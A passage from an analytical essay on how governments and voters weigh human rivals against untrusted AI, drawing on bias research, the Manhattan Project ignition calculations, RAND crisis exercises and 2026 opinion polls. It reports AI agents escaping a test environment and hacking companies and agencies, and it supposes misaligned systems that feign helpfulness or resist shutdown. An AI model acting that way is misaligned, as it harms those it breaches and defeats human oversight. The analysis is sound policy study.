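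Both habits could affect how a government judges an untrusted AI. A leader who talks to a courteous, helpful system every day gets vivid personal evidence about it, but a misaligned system could easily produce the same evidence. An analyst who assessed the system as she would a foreign army would start with the damage it could do if it turned hostile. That would make her more cautious, but she still would not know how likely it was to turn hostile.

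### Biases that favour hawks

Kahneman, who introduced the availability heuristic with Tversky, argues with Renshon in *Hawkish Biases* (2009) that the biases psychologists have recently discovered almost all favour hawkish decisions. In *Hawkish Biases and the Interdisciplinary Study of Conflict Decision-Making*, Renshon and Kahneman (2017) use "hawkish" to mean tending towards suspicion, hostility and aggression during a conflict, and towards less trust and cooperation when the two sides try to settle it.

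They give the example that people exaggerate their own strengths. If leaders on each side of a dispute think they have a 70% chance of winning a war, at least one side is wrong, yet both may prefer fighting to a compromise. Econlib (2015) quotes their account of an experiment by Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, in which people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, ranked themselves against the other players before a wargame. In each of six rounds, the players chose to negotiate, surrender, fight or do something else. The researchers found a link between overconfidence and war.

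Overcoming Bias' *Do Biases Favor Hawks?* records that the argument began with a list of biases from 40 years of psychological research. A list can show the direction of each bias, but not how strong it is in a cabinet meeting. One strong bias towards caution could outweigh several weak ones towards aggression. The list also can't show that a particular hawkish decision was mistaken, since some enemies deserve suspicion.

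Even if the claim is right, hawkish biases do not all push a government towards using an untrusted AI. Suspicion of the rival does, because it makes an attack seem more likely. Overconfidence in the country's army has the opposite effect, because a government that expects to win without help has less reason to risk using the AI. Officials who are overconfident about controlling the AI will be more willing to use it. In the worked example, the 2% risk from the AI came from a 20% chance of misalignment and a 10% chance that a misaligned system would defeat its safeguards. Officials who underestimated the second figure as 2% would get a risk of 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4%, and an expected loss of 0.04 instead of 0.20. That error would lead them to use the AI even if they judged the rival perfectly.

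### Calculating whether the atmosphere would burn

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, weighed a familiar enemy against an unprecedented danger. They feared that Germany would build a bomb first. But at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that their own bomb might set the atmosphere on fire.

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei (fission). *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains the concern that the explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to join together (fusion), which also releases energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction could spread around the world.

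Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the physics in a secret report, LA-602. For air at a given temperature T, they compared the rate at which fusion would produce energy with the rate at which the air would lose it:

safety factor(T) = rate of energy loss(T) / rate of energy production(T)

A reaction can sustain itself only if the safety factor is below 1. To estimate energy production, they needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Nobody had measured this, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei. In one version, they also allowed for the electrical repulsion that keeps nuclei apart at lower energies. They assumed each reaction would release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, the energy from the most energetic outcome.

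Energy would escape because fast nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy would leave the hot region without heating the surrounding air. The calculated losses exceeded energy production at every temperature, even with assumptions that made ignition easier than the physicists thought it was. The safety factor, the ratio of losses to production, fell at very high temperatures, but only bombs far larger than those they were considering could reach those temperatures.

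According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the report nevertheless ended by leaving open a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself, and it recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. The report is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier paper in 1943, but it is uncertain how closely the reasoning before Trinity matched the report.

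Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, had estimated before the test that the explosion would not be hot or dense enough to ignite the air. He later said that ignition was impossible. Wiescher and Langanke are more guarded, saying that scientists could not rule it out without measurements of the fusion rates. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions extrapolated further from known facts. He had a motive to say this, since he wanted to reassure people about the hydrogen bomb.

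Scientists did not measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse until the 1950s, when a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used an accelerator built for the purpose. The nuclei fused less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1979, Weaver and Wood calculated that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the air or the oceans under any circumstances. Even an ocean with 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, would need a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite it.

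### Compton's three in a million

Oppenheimer, who directed the scientific work on the bomb, took Teller's concern to Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. Buck wrote in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959 that Compton had decided the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance of catastrophe was below three in a million.

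There are good reasons to doubt that figure. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton, and he denied that anyone had calculated a probability. The method in LA-602 supports him on this point, because it produces a ratio of energy loss to energy production, not a probability of disaster. Many of Buck's quotations also repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Sources also disagree about the date of the lakeside meeting. Nautilus gives July 1943, while Wiescher and Langanke give the summer of 1942, which fits better with Teller raising the danger at Berkeley that year.

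Compton's concern is better established than his threshold, because he described the concern in his memoir. But if he did say both things to Buck, they conflict. In the first statement he rejected any chance of ending mankind, however small, which is close to probability neglect, but in the second he accepted a chance below three in a million.

A threshold like this also implies a judgment about how the two losses compare. Suppose, for illustration, that the bomb would reduce the chance of a Nazi victory by one percentage point. At a three-in-a-million risk of ending mankind, building it would be worthwhile only if the end of mankind was less than about 3,300 times as bad as a Nazi victory (0.01 / 0.000003). Someone who thought the end of mankind was a million times as bad should have refused to build the bomb.

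It would also be hard to confirm that the risk was so low. Suppose the calculation found no danger, but there was a 1% chance that it contained a serious mistake, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the atmosphere would ignite if it did. The overall risk would be 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is more than three times the supposed limit. For a very unlikely catastrophe, the chance of an error in the argument can matter more than its conclusion.

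### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project's scientists had sound reasons to fear Germany. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, was working on uranium for the German government. Some of them also knew the enemy personally. Bethe and Teller had fled the Nazis, and Teller had been a fellow student of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a prominent German nuclear physicist. These experiences gave them real knowledge of German science and also made the threat unusually vivid.

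Yet the race they feared was largely imaginary. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942. Its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, and the money and effort went into the V-2 rocket instead. But Bethe assumed German scientists would also have thought of a hydrogen bomb, so he agreed to work on one even though the idea seemed terrible to him.

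It is hard to say how much vividness contributed to this mistake. Germany kept its work secret, and preparing for a 10% chance of a German bomb could have been sensible even though the bomb never came. But assuming that a rival must be doing the same as oneself is a poor substitute for evidence. American analysts made a similar error about Iraq in 2002, when they concluded that aluminium tubes imported for conventional rockets were for enriching uranium. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* suggests that considering several explanations at once would help prevent such errors.

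The German threat had certainly gone by May 1945, when Germany surrendered, two months before Trinity, but the project continued. Its staff and spending had peaked around 1944 but fell rapidly only after the autumn of 1945, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to continue. But Compton had weighed the risk against Nazi slavery, and because the government was now taking it for a different purpose, it needed to be weighed again.

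The same problem could arise with an untrusted AI. In the worked example, using the system makes sense only if the chance of an attack is above 20%. A government that turned it on when it estimated the chance at 30% should turn it off if new intelligence lowers the estimate to 5%. That may be difficult once its armed forces depend on the system, and impossible if the system resists. Officials could at least decide in advance which findings about the rival would make them reconsider.

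German leaders also heard that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit and did not get a clear answer. Speer recalled that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star but sometimes joked about it. This danger was not why Germany failed to pursue the bomb. At Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, Enrico Fermi reportedly took joking bets on whether the Trinity test would destroy New Mexico or the whole world.

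James Conant's reaction at the Trinity test suggests how quickly an abstract danger can become vivid. Conant, a senior official on the project, saw a flash that was brighter and longer than he had expected, and his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire. People around him had been joking about that possibility minutes before. The length of the flash was his only new evidence about the probability of ignition, but for a moment the catastrophe seemed real.

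The case counts against the simplest version of probability neglect. A vivid, terrifying enemy did not stop the scientists from taking seriously a danger no one had ever seen, and the physicists who examined that danger calculated whether it could happen. Their estimate of it proved much more accurate than their estimate of the enemy. Fear of the enemy may still have made them more willing to test the bomb before anyone had measured how easily nitrogen fuses. Compton recalled concluding with Oppenheimer that further experiments would be necessary.

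Officials would find it harder to repeat this success with AI. The physicists could calculate the danger because they understood the forces involved well, but no comparable equation describes an AI system's aims. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, thought even the nuclear calculations might miss something. Before an underwater test in 1946, he warned that the best human intellect "has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" in new territory. He also objected to taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe, which, read literally, would make its probability irrelevant. His warning about imagination is more persuasive, and it applies even more strongly to AI.

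### Exercises with a hostile state and a rogue AI

More recent evidence comes from crisis exercises, in which players sometimes have to consider both dangers at once. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran over two months from the spring of 2025. The 50 participants played senior American security officials. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

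Each exercise had two stages. In the first, a huge cyberattack took control of vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

All four groups discussed who was most likely to have launched the attack, and the response they wanted depended on the answer. Players said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and that they would want a forceful response to discourage China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

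Players thought these responses were incompatible because it would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its help. Mistaking a rogue AI for a Chinese attack could drive away the country whose cooperation mattered most, and the opposite mistake could leave Taiwan exposed. The players also identified steps that would make sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

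The exercises show that experienced people can take a rogue AI seriously as a suspect, but the designers made this easier by choosing loss of control as a main theme and including containment of AI agents among the first-stage options. Smith and colleagues do not report what probability players gave each suspect, so the exercises cannot show whether China came to mind too readily. Players were also responding to an attack that had already happened, and did not have to decide whether to use an untrusted AI against China.

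The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise that introduced the suspects in a different order. It began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory and later added signs of foreign interference. Researchers could give every group the same evidence but vary which suspect appeared first. If groups that heard about the foreign state first blamed it more, the order in which the suspects came to mind would be affecting their judgment.

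### Training people to judge probabilities

Several experiments suggest that training can improve officials' estimates. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a random subset of officials first spent an average of two minutes reading an explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the correct answers (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better.

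Misplaced certainty makes the score much worse. If statements that officials consider 90% likely are true only 57% of the time, their average score on those statements is 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9² = 0.354. If they said 57% each time, it would be 0.245.

Officials who read the explanation had an average score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better), an improvement of about 6%. Greater caution accounted for 91% of that improvement. Both groups still did worse on average than someone who answered 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.250.

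Longer training has also worked. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, randomly assigned some volunteers to a one-hour online course on reducing cognitive biases, and those volunteers forecast international events significantly better than the others. Kelly and Mandel found that a course of six videos improved intelligence analysts' accuracy. The two-minute explanation is impressive mainly because it took so little time. Officials answered only one survey, so the study cannot show whether the benefit lasted.

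Officials could make a mistake by hedging more when they estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* advises officials who consider something unlikely to treat its chances as closer to 40% than 10%. That may work for statements about current affairs, many of which are true, but most imaginable catastrophes never happen. An official who applied the advice to the AI in the worked example would replace a correct estimate of 2% with one that is far too high.

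The Brier score is also a poor way to detect errors in small probabilities. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 2%, an estimate of 0.5% has an expected score only 0.000225 worse than an estimate of 2%. The two-minute training improved scores by about 75 times that much. But in the worked example, the difference between 0.5% and 2% decides whether the government should turn the system on. Officials could therefore do very well on a forecasting course and still make the error that matters most here.

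## Polls that set AI danger beside human threats

A leader choosing between a rival and an untrusted AI also has to consider what voters will accept. During 2026, American pollsters repeatedly asked about rogue AI, human misuse of AI and competition with China. None asked people to make the leader's exact choice, but several asked them to compare parts of it.

### People using AI, or AI acting alone

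The closest comparison comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 American adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. They asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those interviewed, 52% worried more about humans using AI and 33% worried more about autonomous agents, while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

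A CBS/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September produced the same order. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most respondents worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Since a majority expressed each worry, the order doesn't depend on making respondents choose between them.

We would expect both results if a human culprit makes a danger more vivid, but there are more ordinary explanations. People already use AI to deceive and steal, so someone who just thinks misuse is more likely would give the same answer. "Humans" also covers swindlers, terrorists, companies and the respondent's own government as well as foreign enemies. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and some of them may have had those leaders in mind when they chose humans. The 52%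 is therefore not the share of Americans who fear a visible rival more than misaligned AI.

Many people who worried more about misuse were also concerned about the other danger. In answer to a separate question, 73% of respondents said they were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At least 25% of all respondents must therefore have worried more about human misuse and also been concerned about survival, which is nearly half of those who chose misuse.

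Quinnipiac also offered four options for the pace of AI development. Among respondents, 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

### One fear in several wordings

How many Americans fear for humanity's survival depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Politico commissioned Public First, a London research firm, to survey 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk. Together they make up the 63% who saw a "real possibility" of destruction, a phrase that Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) quotes from Politico.

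Two other polls used more demanding wording. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll of 2,545 adults that ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos ran from 9 to 13 October.

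| Poll (2026) | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | The growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or there is a significant risk | 37% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 38% |
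| Politico, September | Almost certain, or a significant or moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

The strong answers fall between 27% and 38%, and the weaker ones push the total to 63% or more. Depending on which answers are counted, a campaigner could truthfully claim that a quarter or three-quarters of Americans fear extinction. Fewer people choose even the word "concerned" when they are offered other words. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in the spring to pick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% picked "cautious" and 47% "concerned".

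### Why concern does not reveal probability neglect

Respondents answered these questions in words rather than probabilities, and people use the same words for different odds. One person may call a 1% chance of extinction a moderate risk, while another may use the phrase only for a 30% chance. Concern is even harder to interpret, because it can reflect how likely someone thinks the harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it might come or how upsetting it is to imagine. Two people who put the chance of human extinction at 1% and 50% could both reasonably say they are very concerned about it. These polls can't test for probability neglect, because that requires checking whether concern changes when the stated odds change, and none of the questions stated any odds.

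The Argument's survey partly connects belief with priority, because the same voters answered both questions. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters held the belief without giving AI that priority, which is about 93% of those who thought extinction was likely.

These voters responded differently from the people in the shock experiments, who paid heavily to avoid a small chance of a shock. The voters called an enormous loss likely but gave it little weight. They might be showing the kind of neglect in which people treat a real risk as if it did not exist. But Jain's title says they don't care, which is more than the numbers show. A voter might expect extinction in two hundred years, or think that no politician can prevent it, and reasonably put the cost of living first. Others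 may have ticked "likely" without thinking hard about what it meant.

### Rating likelihood and impact separately

An older survey avoids part of this problem. In 2018, researchers at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked 2,000 Americans separately how likely each of 15 global risks was and how large its impact would be. GovAI's *Appendix C* gives the averages. A higher impact score means a worse outcome.

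| Risk | Average likelihood | Average impact |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between major countries | 60% | 2.68 |
| Terrorist attacks | 60% | 2.62 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely of the 15 risks, and only a failure to address climate change had a lower impact score. Multiplying average likelihood by average impact gives 1.61 for conflict between major countries and 1.03 for AI, so the public in 2018 rated conflict about one and a half times as high. Each person rated only about five of the 15 risks, and many did not rate both AI and conflict between major countries.

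"Harmful consequences of AI" might mean a lost job or a biased hiring program, which could reasonably get a low impact score, so that score doesn't show that people could not picture an AI catastrophe. When the same survey asked about specific problems, the gap disappeared. On average, people gave a 60% chance that a failure of value alignment, meaning AI systems whose aims depart from human values, would affect large numbers of Americans, and they gave the same chance for a US–China arms race in AI. They also rated the two almost equally important (2.55 and 2.52).

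Importance did not follow likelihood closely in these answers. Surveillance scored 69% for likelihood and autonomous weapons 55%, but their importance scores were almost the same, at 2.56 and 2.58. People may have paid little attention to the odds, or they may have thought autonomous weapons would do more harm if they did affect people. GovAI did not ask how much harm these specific problems would do, so the numbers fit either explanation.

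Chapman University in California surveys Americans about their fears every year, and its 2026 survey reached 1,221 adults between 7 and 21 April. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that 58% were afraid or very afraid of American involvement in another world war, 51.9% of AI harming the political process, and 49.7% of AI harming the economy. World war rose from sixth place in 2025 to second, and Christopher Bader, one of the survey's leaders, linked the rise to the conflict with Iran. A war in the news is easy to recall, but it may also make a larger war more likely, so the rise is not evidence that respondents misjudged the risk.

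Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) emphasizes AI's first appearance in the top ten, in third and seventh place. According to Gazzetta, though, this was also the first year Chapman asked specifically about AI, so the new entries cannot show that fear had grown. The order of the list is more informative. Both AI fears ranked above cyberterrorism and Iran using nuclear weapons, which counts against the view that a named enemy always frightens people more than a machine does. However, these fears were about damage to politics and the economy, not an AI system with aims of its own.

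### Familiarity with AI

The Chapman survey is also relevant to the worry that officials who use an AI system every day will come to trust it. Among people who used AI at least weekly, 46% feared what it would do to politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger gap. In June and July, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month.

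Trouble-free use may have reassured people, as it reassured the students who pressed buttons and never saw the rare loss. Alternatively, people who already liked AI may have used it more. The pattern by age in Annenberg's survey makes the first explanation less convincing. If use alone built trust, adults under 30 should have been less worried than those over 65, because they used AI more. Yet 47% of the younger group expected a negative effect, compared with 30% of the older group.

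### Safety against the lead over China

Polls about China come closer to the government's problem when they ask what people would give up. Surveys that don't ask for a trade-off provide the weakest evidence. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. This difference matters because people rated each goal separately and could have called every goal important.

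Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that Republicans were keener than Democrats on competing with countries like China, but that similar shares of both parties gave high priority to human control. If concern about a rival displaced concern about controlling AI, we would expect a smaller share of Republicans to have prioritized control. Republicans were less worried about speed, however, with 54% saying that AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats.

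Several pollsters asked people to choose between developing AI carefully and staying ahead of other countries. In a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters from 12–15 December 2025, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% favored developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% favored staying ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

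The wording partly explains these margins. Hardly anyone opposes being careful or responsible, and neither question included losing as a consequence of caution. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a question that did. Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April whether they would want stricter rules for AI even if this might hand China the lead, and a majority said they would. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even with that risk. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority also chose stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive. Yet most people in that survey also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress.

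Politico's poll is the best evidence on the other side. Asked to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% of Americans favoured a pause and 31% did not. But Goddard reports that people were split on whether slowing down would be acceptable if the country might fall behind. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) adds that nearly half of those who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 thought the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if it had to take risks to keep its lead. Most Trump voters also saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (61%, adding up the figures in The Blaze). Unless almost all of those who wanted to keep the lead came from the other 39%, some Trump voters must have accepted a danger to humanity in order to stay ahead.

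That may be the error described in this research, or it may be a considered judgment that a Chinese lead would be worse. Someone who expects China to build the same systems with fewer precautions could think that an American pause would strengthen China without reducing the danger from AI.

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. Across the six countries, support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%, and between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The American figures, 48% and 63%, fall within both ranges. Rivalry with China is a much larger theme in American politics than in Spanish, so if it reduced fear of AI, Americans should have been less afraid than the others. The polls show no sign of that effect, though the countries differ in many other ways.

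In the CBS/YouGov survey, most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China and also wanted development to slow down. Both would be possible if China slowed down too. It is just as likely that many respondents had never considered the two wishes together, as a government would have to.

### Where concern about China comes from

RAND, which ran the crisis exercises, surveyed 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. Its *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, including 37% who rated it 10. Asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 72% again answered 6 or more, including 38% who answered 10.

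The researchers then compared these answers with how familiar people said they were with AI, adjusting for sex, education and age. People more familiar with AI thought American leadership was more important, but they were no more or less concerned about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that concern about Chinese leadership comes from people's general view of competition with China and has little to do with AI.

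If that is right, people can be alarmed about a rival's AI without knowing much about AI, because they already have an opinion of the rival. To worry about misalignment, they need at least a rough idea of how a system could acquire aims that nobody intended. This supports the view that a visible rival alarms people more easily. However, RAND did not ask about misaligned AI, so we don't know whether concern about it would have varied with familiarity. A rival that leads in a technology is also less alarming than one that attacks.

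### Sponsors and wording

Organisations with a stake in the answer paid for some of the polls on this subject. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on one from the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, published a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters in 2023. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

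A sponsor can get a helpful headline without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask, which alternatives to offer and which results to publish. It is somewhat reassuring that these two groups' findings agree in direction with those of news organisations that have less at stake, though the percentages differ. In September 2026, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI development would be a good thing, while 13% called it a bad thing. About a third were unsure or did not answer, which is a more likely reason for the drop from 72% in 2023 than a collapse in support during a year when AI agents were breaking into other people's computers.

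Some poll questions are too ambiguous to be useful here. In February and March, Annenberg asked what effect AI would have on "U.S. competition with China" over the next ten years. Of those polled, 43% expected a negative effect, 5% expected a positive one, and 30% were not sure. A negative effect could mean that America falls behind or that the contest becomes more dangerous, and these are reasons for opposite policies.

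### After the AI break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) describes this and later disclosures that agents from major technology firms had breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and several government agencies. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns.

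Before July, people imagining AI agents acting against human wishes had mostly fiction and laboratory tests to draw on. Afterwards they could recall real cases, with dates and victims. If ease of recall shapes how people judge this danger, fear of AI should have risen.

Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after July and found no rise in pessimism about AI. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In late September, 53% said so. The March poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to *Public anxiety surges as AI integration outpaces trust*. Given both polls' margins of error, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, so a large increase in pessimism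 is unlikely, but the polls could have missed a small one.

The 55% in March was already 11 points higher than in April 2025, so the big shift towards a negative view came before anyone had heard of the break-ins. Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people in February–March and again between 16 June and 19 July, when the news was only starting to emerge. The share of the full sample expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference well within sampling error. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Views about AI can therefore shift quickly, and here they shifted on local data centres, which people can see.

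Other polls give a mixed picture. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans held that view in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, compared with the 64% in AP-NORC's September survey. The two firms polled different samples, so the lower figure doesn't show that concern fell, but it doesn't suggest a surge either. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. The September figure was the highest since the series began in March, and so above every reading from before the break-ins. But the increase since August was within the margin of error, and both readings came after the first disclosure.

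Even a clear rise would have been hard to attribute. In the same weeks, the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%. The Straits Times reports that by 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed news of the calls for a slowdown.

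The Quinnipiac question might have missed a real change because it is about people's daily lives, and a break-in at Hugging Face didn't affect most people's. Someone could have become much more afraid of uncontrolled agents and still have given the same answer about whether AI helps or harms them at work. Quinnipiac's question about humans and autonomous agents would be a much better test, but only after the pollsters repeat it. The September result can serve as a baseline for the next incident.

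The break-ins may also have given people little that they couldn't already picture. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press for its story on the AP-NORC poll, brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everyone, and said that people relate to it. One man's remark doesn't show what the country thinks, but Hollywood has been filming this danger for forty years, so people already have some images of it.

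In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll in October, 73% rated AI hacking of secure computer systems a high risk, more than for any other danger listed, while 33% said the same of human extinction. The agents had hacked systems several times that summer, so hacking deserved a higher rating than a danger that has never occurred. The 40-point gap may also reflect how easily people remembered the incidents, but there is no earlier result to compare it with. If people do judge AI by its recent misdeeds, they may have come to expect more hacking without thinking a catastrophe is much nearer.

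The latest poll comes from Russia, where Naked Science and Russian Field surveyed 1,800 adults online on 3–6 November. They asked whether fears that AI could slip out of human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% called them definitely justified and 41% mostly justified, while 31% thought them exaggerated. The question is better balanced than most because it includes an answer for doubters. Older Russians were more worried than younger ones, at 68% of those over 60 and 49% of those under 30. In the United States, younger people are more pessimistic. In ABC's poll, 65% of those under 30 said AI is bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over.

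### Does a rival crowd out AI risk?

Large majorities of Americans say they are concerned about AI and human survival, and also that Chinese leadership would trouble them. This contradicts the simplest version of the claim, that people who have a human enemy to worry about will hardly think about dangerous AI. Asked to choose, most put safety first, both before and after the break-ins. Naming the enemy also made no obvious difference. About a fifth of people chose the rival side both in the Fox News question, which mentioned China, and in the Reuters/Ipsos question, which did not.

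A weaker version of the claim remains plausible. More people worry about humans misusing AI than about AI acting alone, and support for slowing down seems to shrink when a question mentions falling behind. Two questions in Politico's poll suggest this second effect, but they differed in more than the mention of a rival. Only an experiment that assigns messages at random can separate the effect of mentioning a rival from the effect of the other wording.

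The polls also describe a milder human threat than the one in the government's choice. In most of them, the danger is that another country will have better technology. People may accept that risk for the sake of safety but be much less willing to do so when they expect missiles. None of the questions mentions an attack that the AI could prevent, and in most of them "safety" could refer to jobs, privacy or children as easily as to a system with aims of its own. Support for keeping AI under human control doesn't show whether a voter would leave an untrusted system switched off while an enemy prepared for war.

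## Experiments on messages about AI risk and rivalry with China

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not predicted. They suggest that some respondents may think their country needs the technology even though it is dangerous. If so, public fear of AI would not necessarily stop a government from turning to an untrusted system. But people who follow war news closely may have concluded both that AI is risky and that armies need it, without either belief causing the other.

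### What random assignment adds

An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the message each person reads. If a researcher tosses a coin for each of 2,000 people, the two groups will have roughly the same mix of ages, politics and earlier opinions. If their answers then differ by more than chance can explain, the message must have caused the difference.

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 39% of Americans supported developing AI weapons, and 53% did if another country was working on them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Two poll questions don't allow as clean a comparison as an experiment. If the same people answered both, some may have treated the second as a hint to reconsider.

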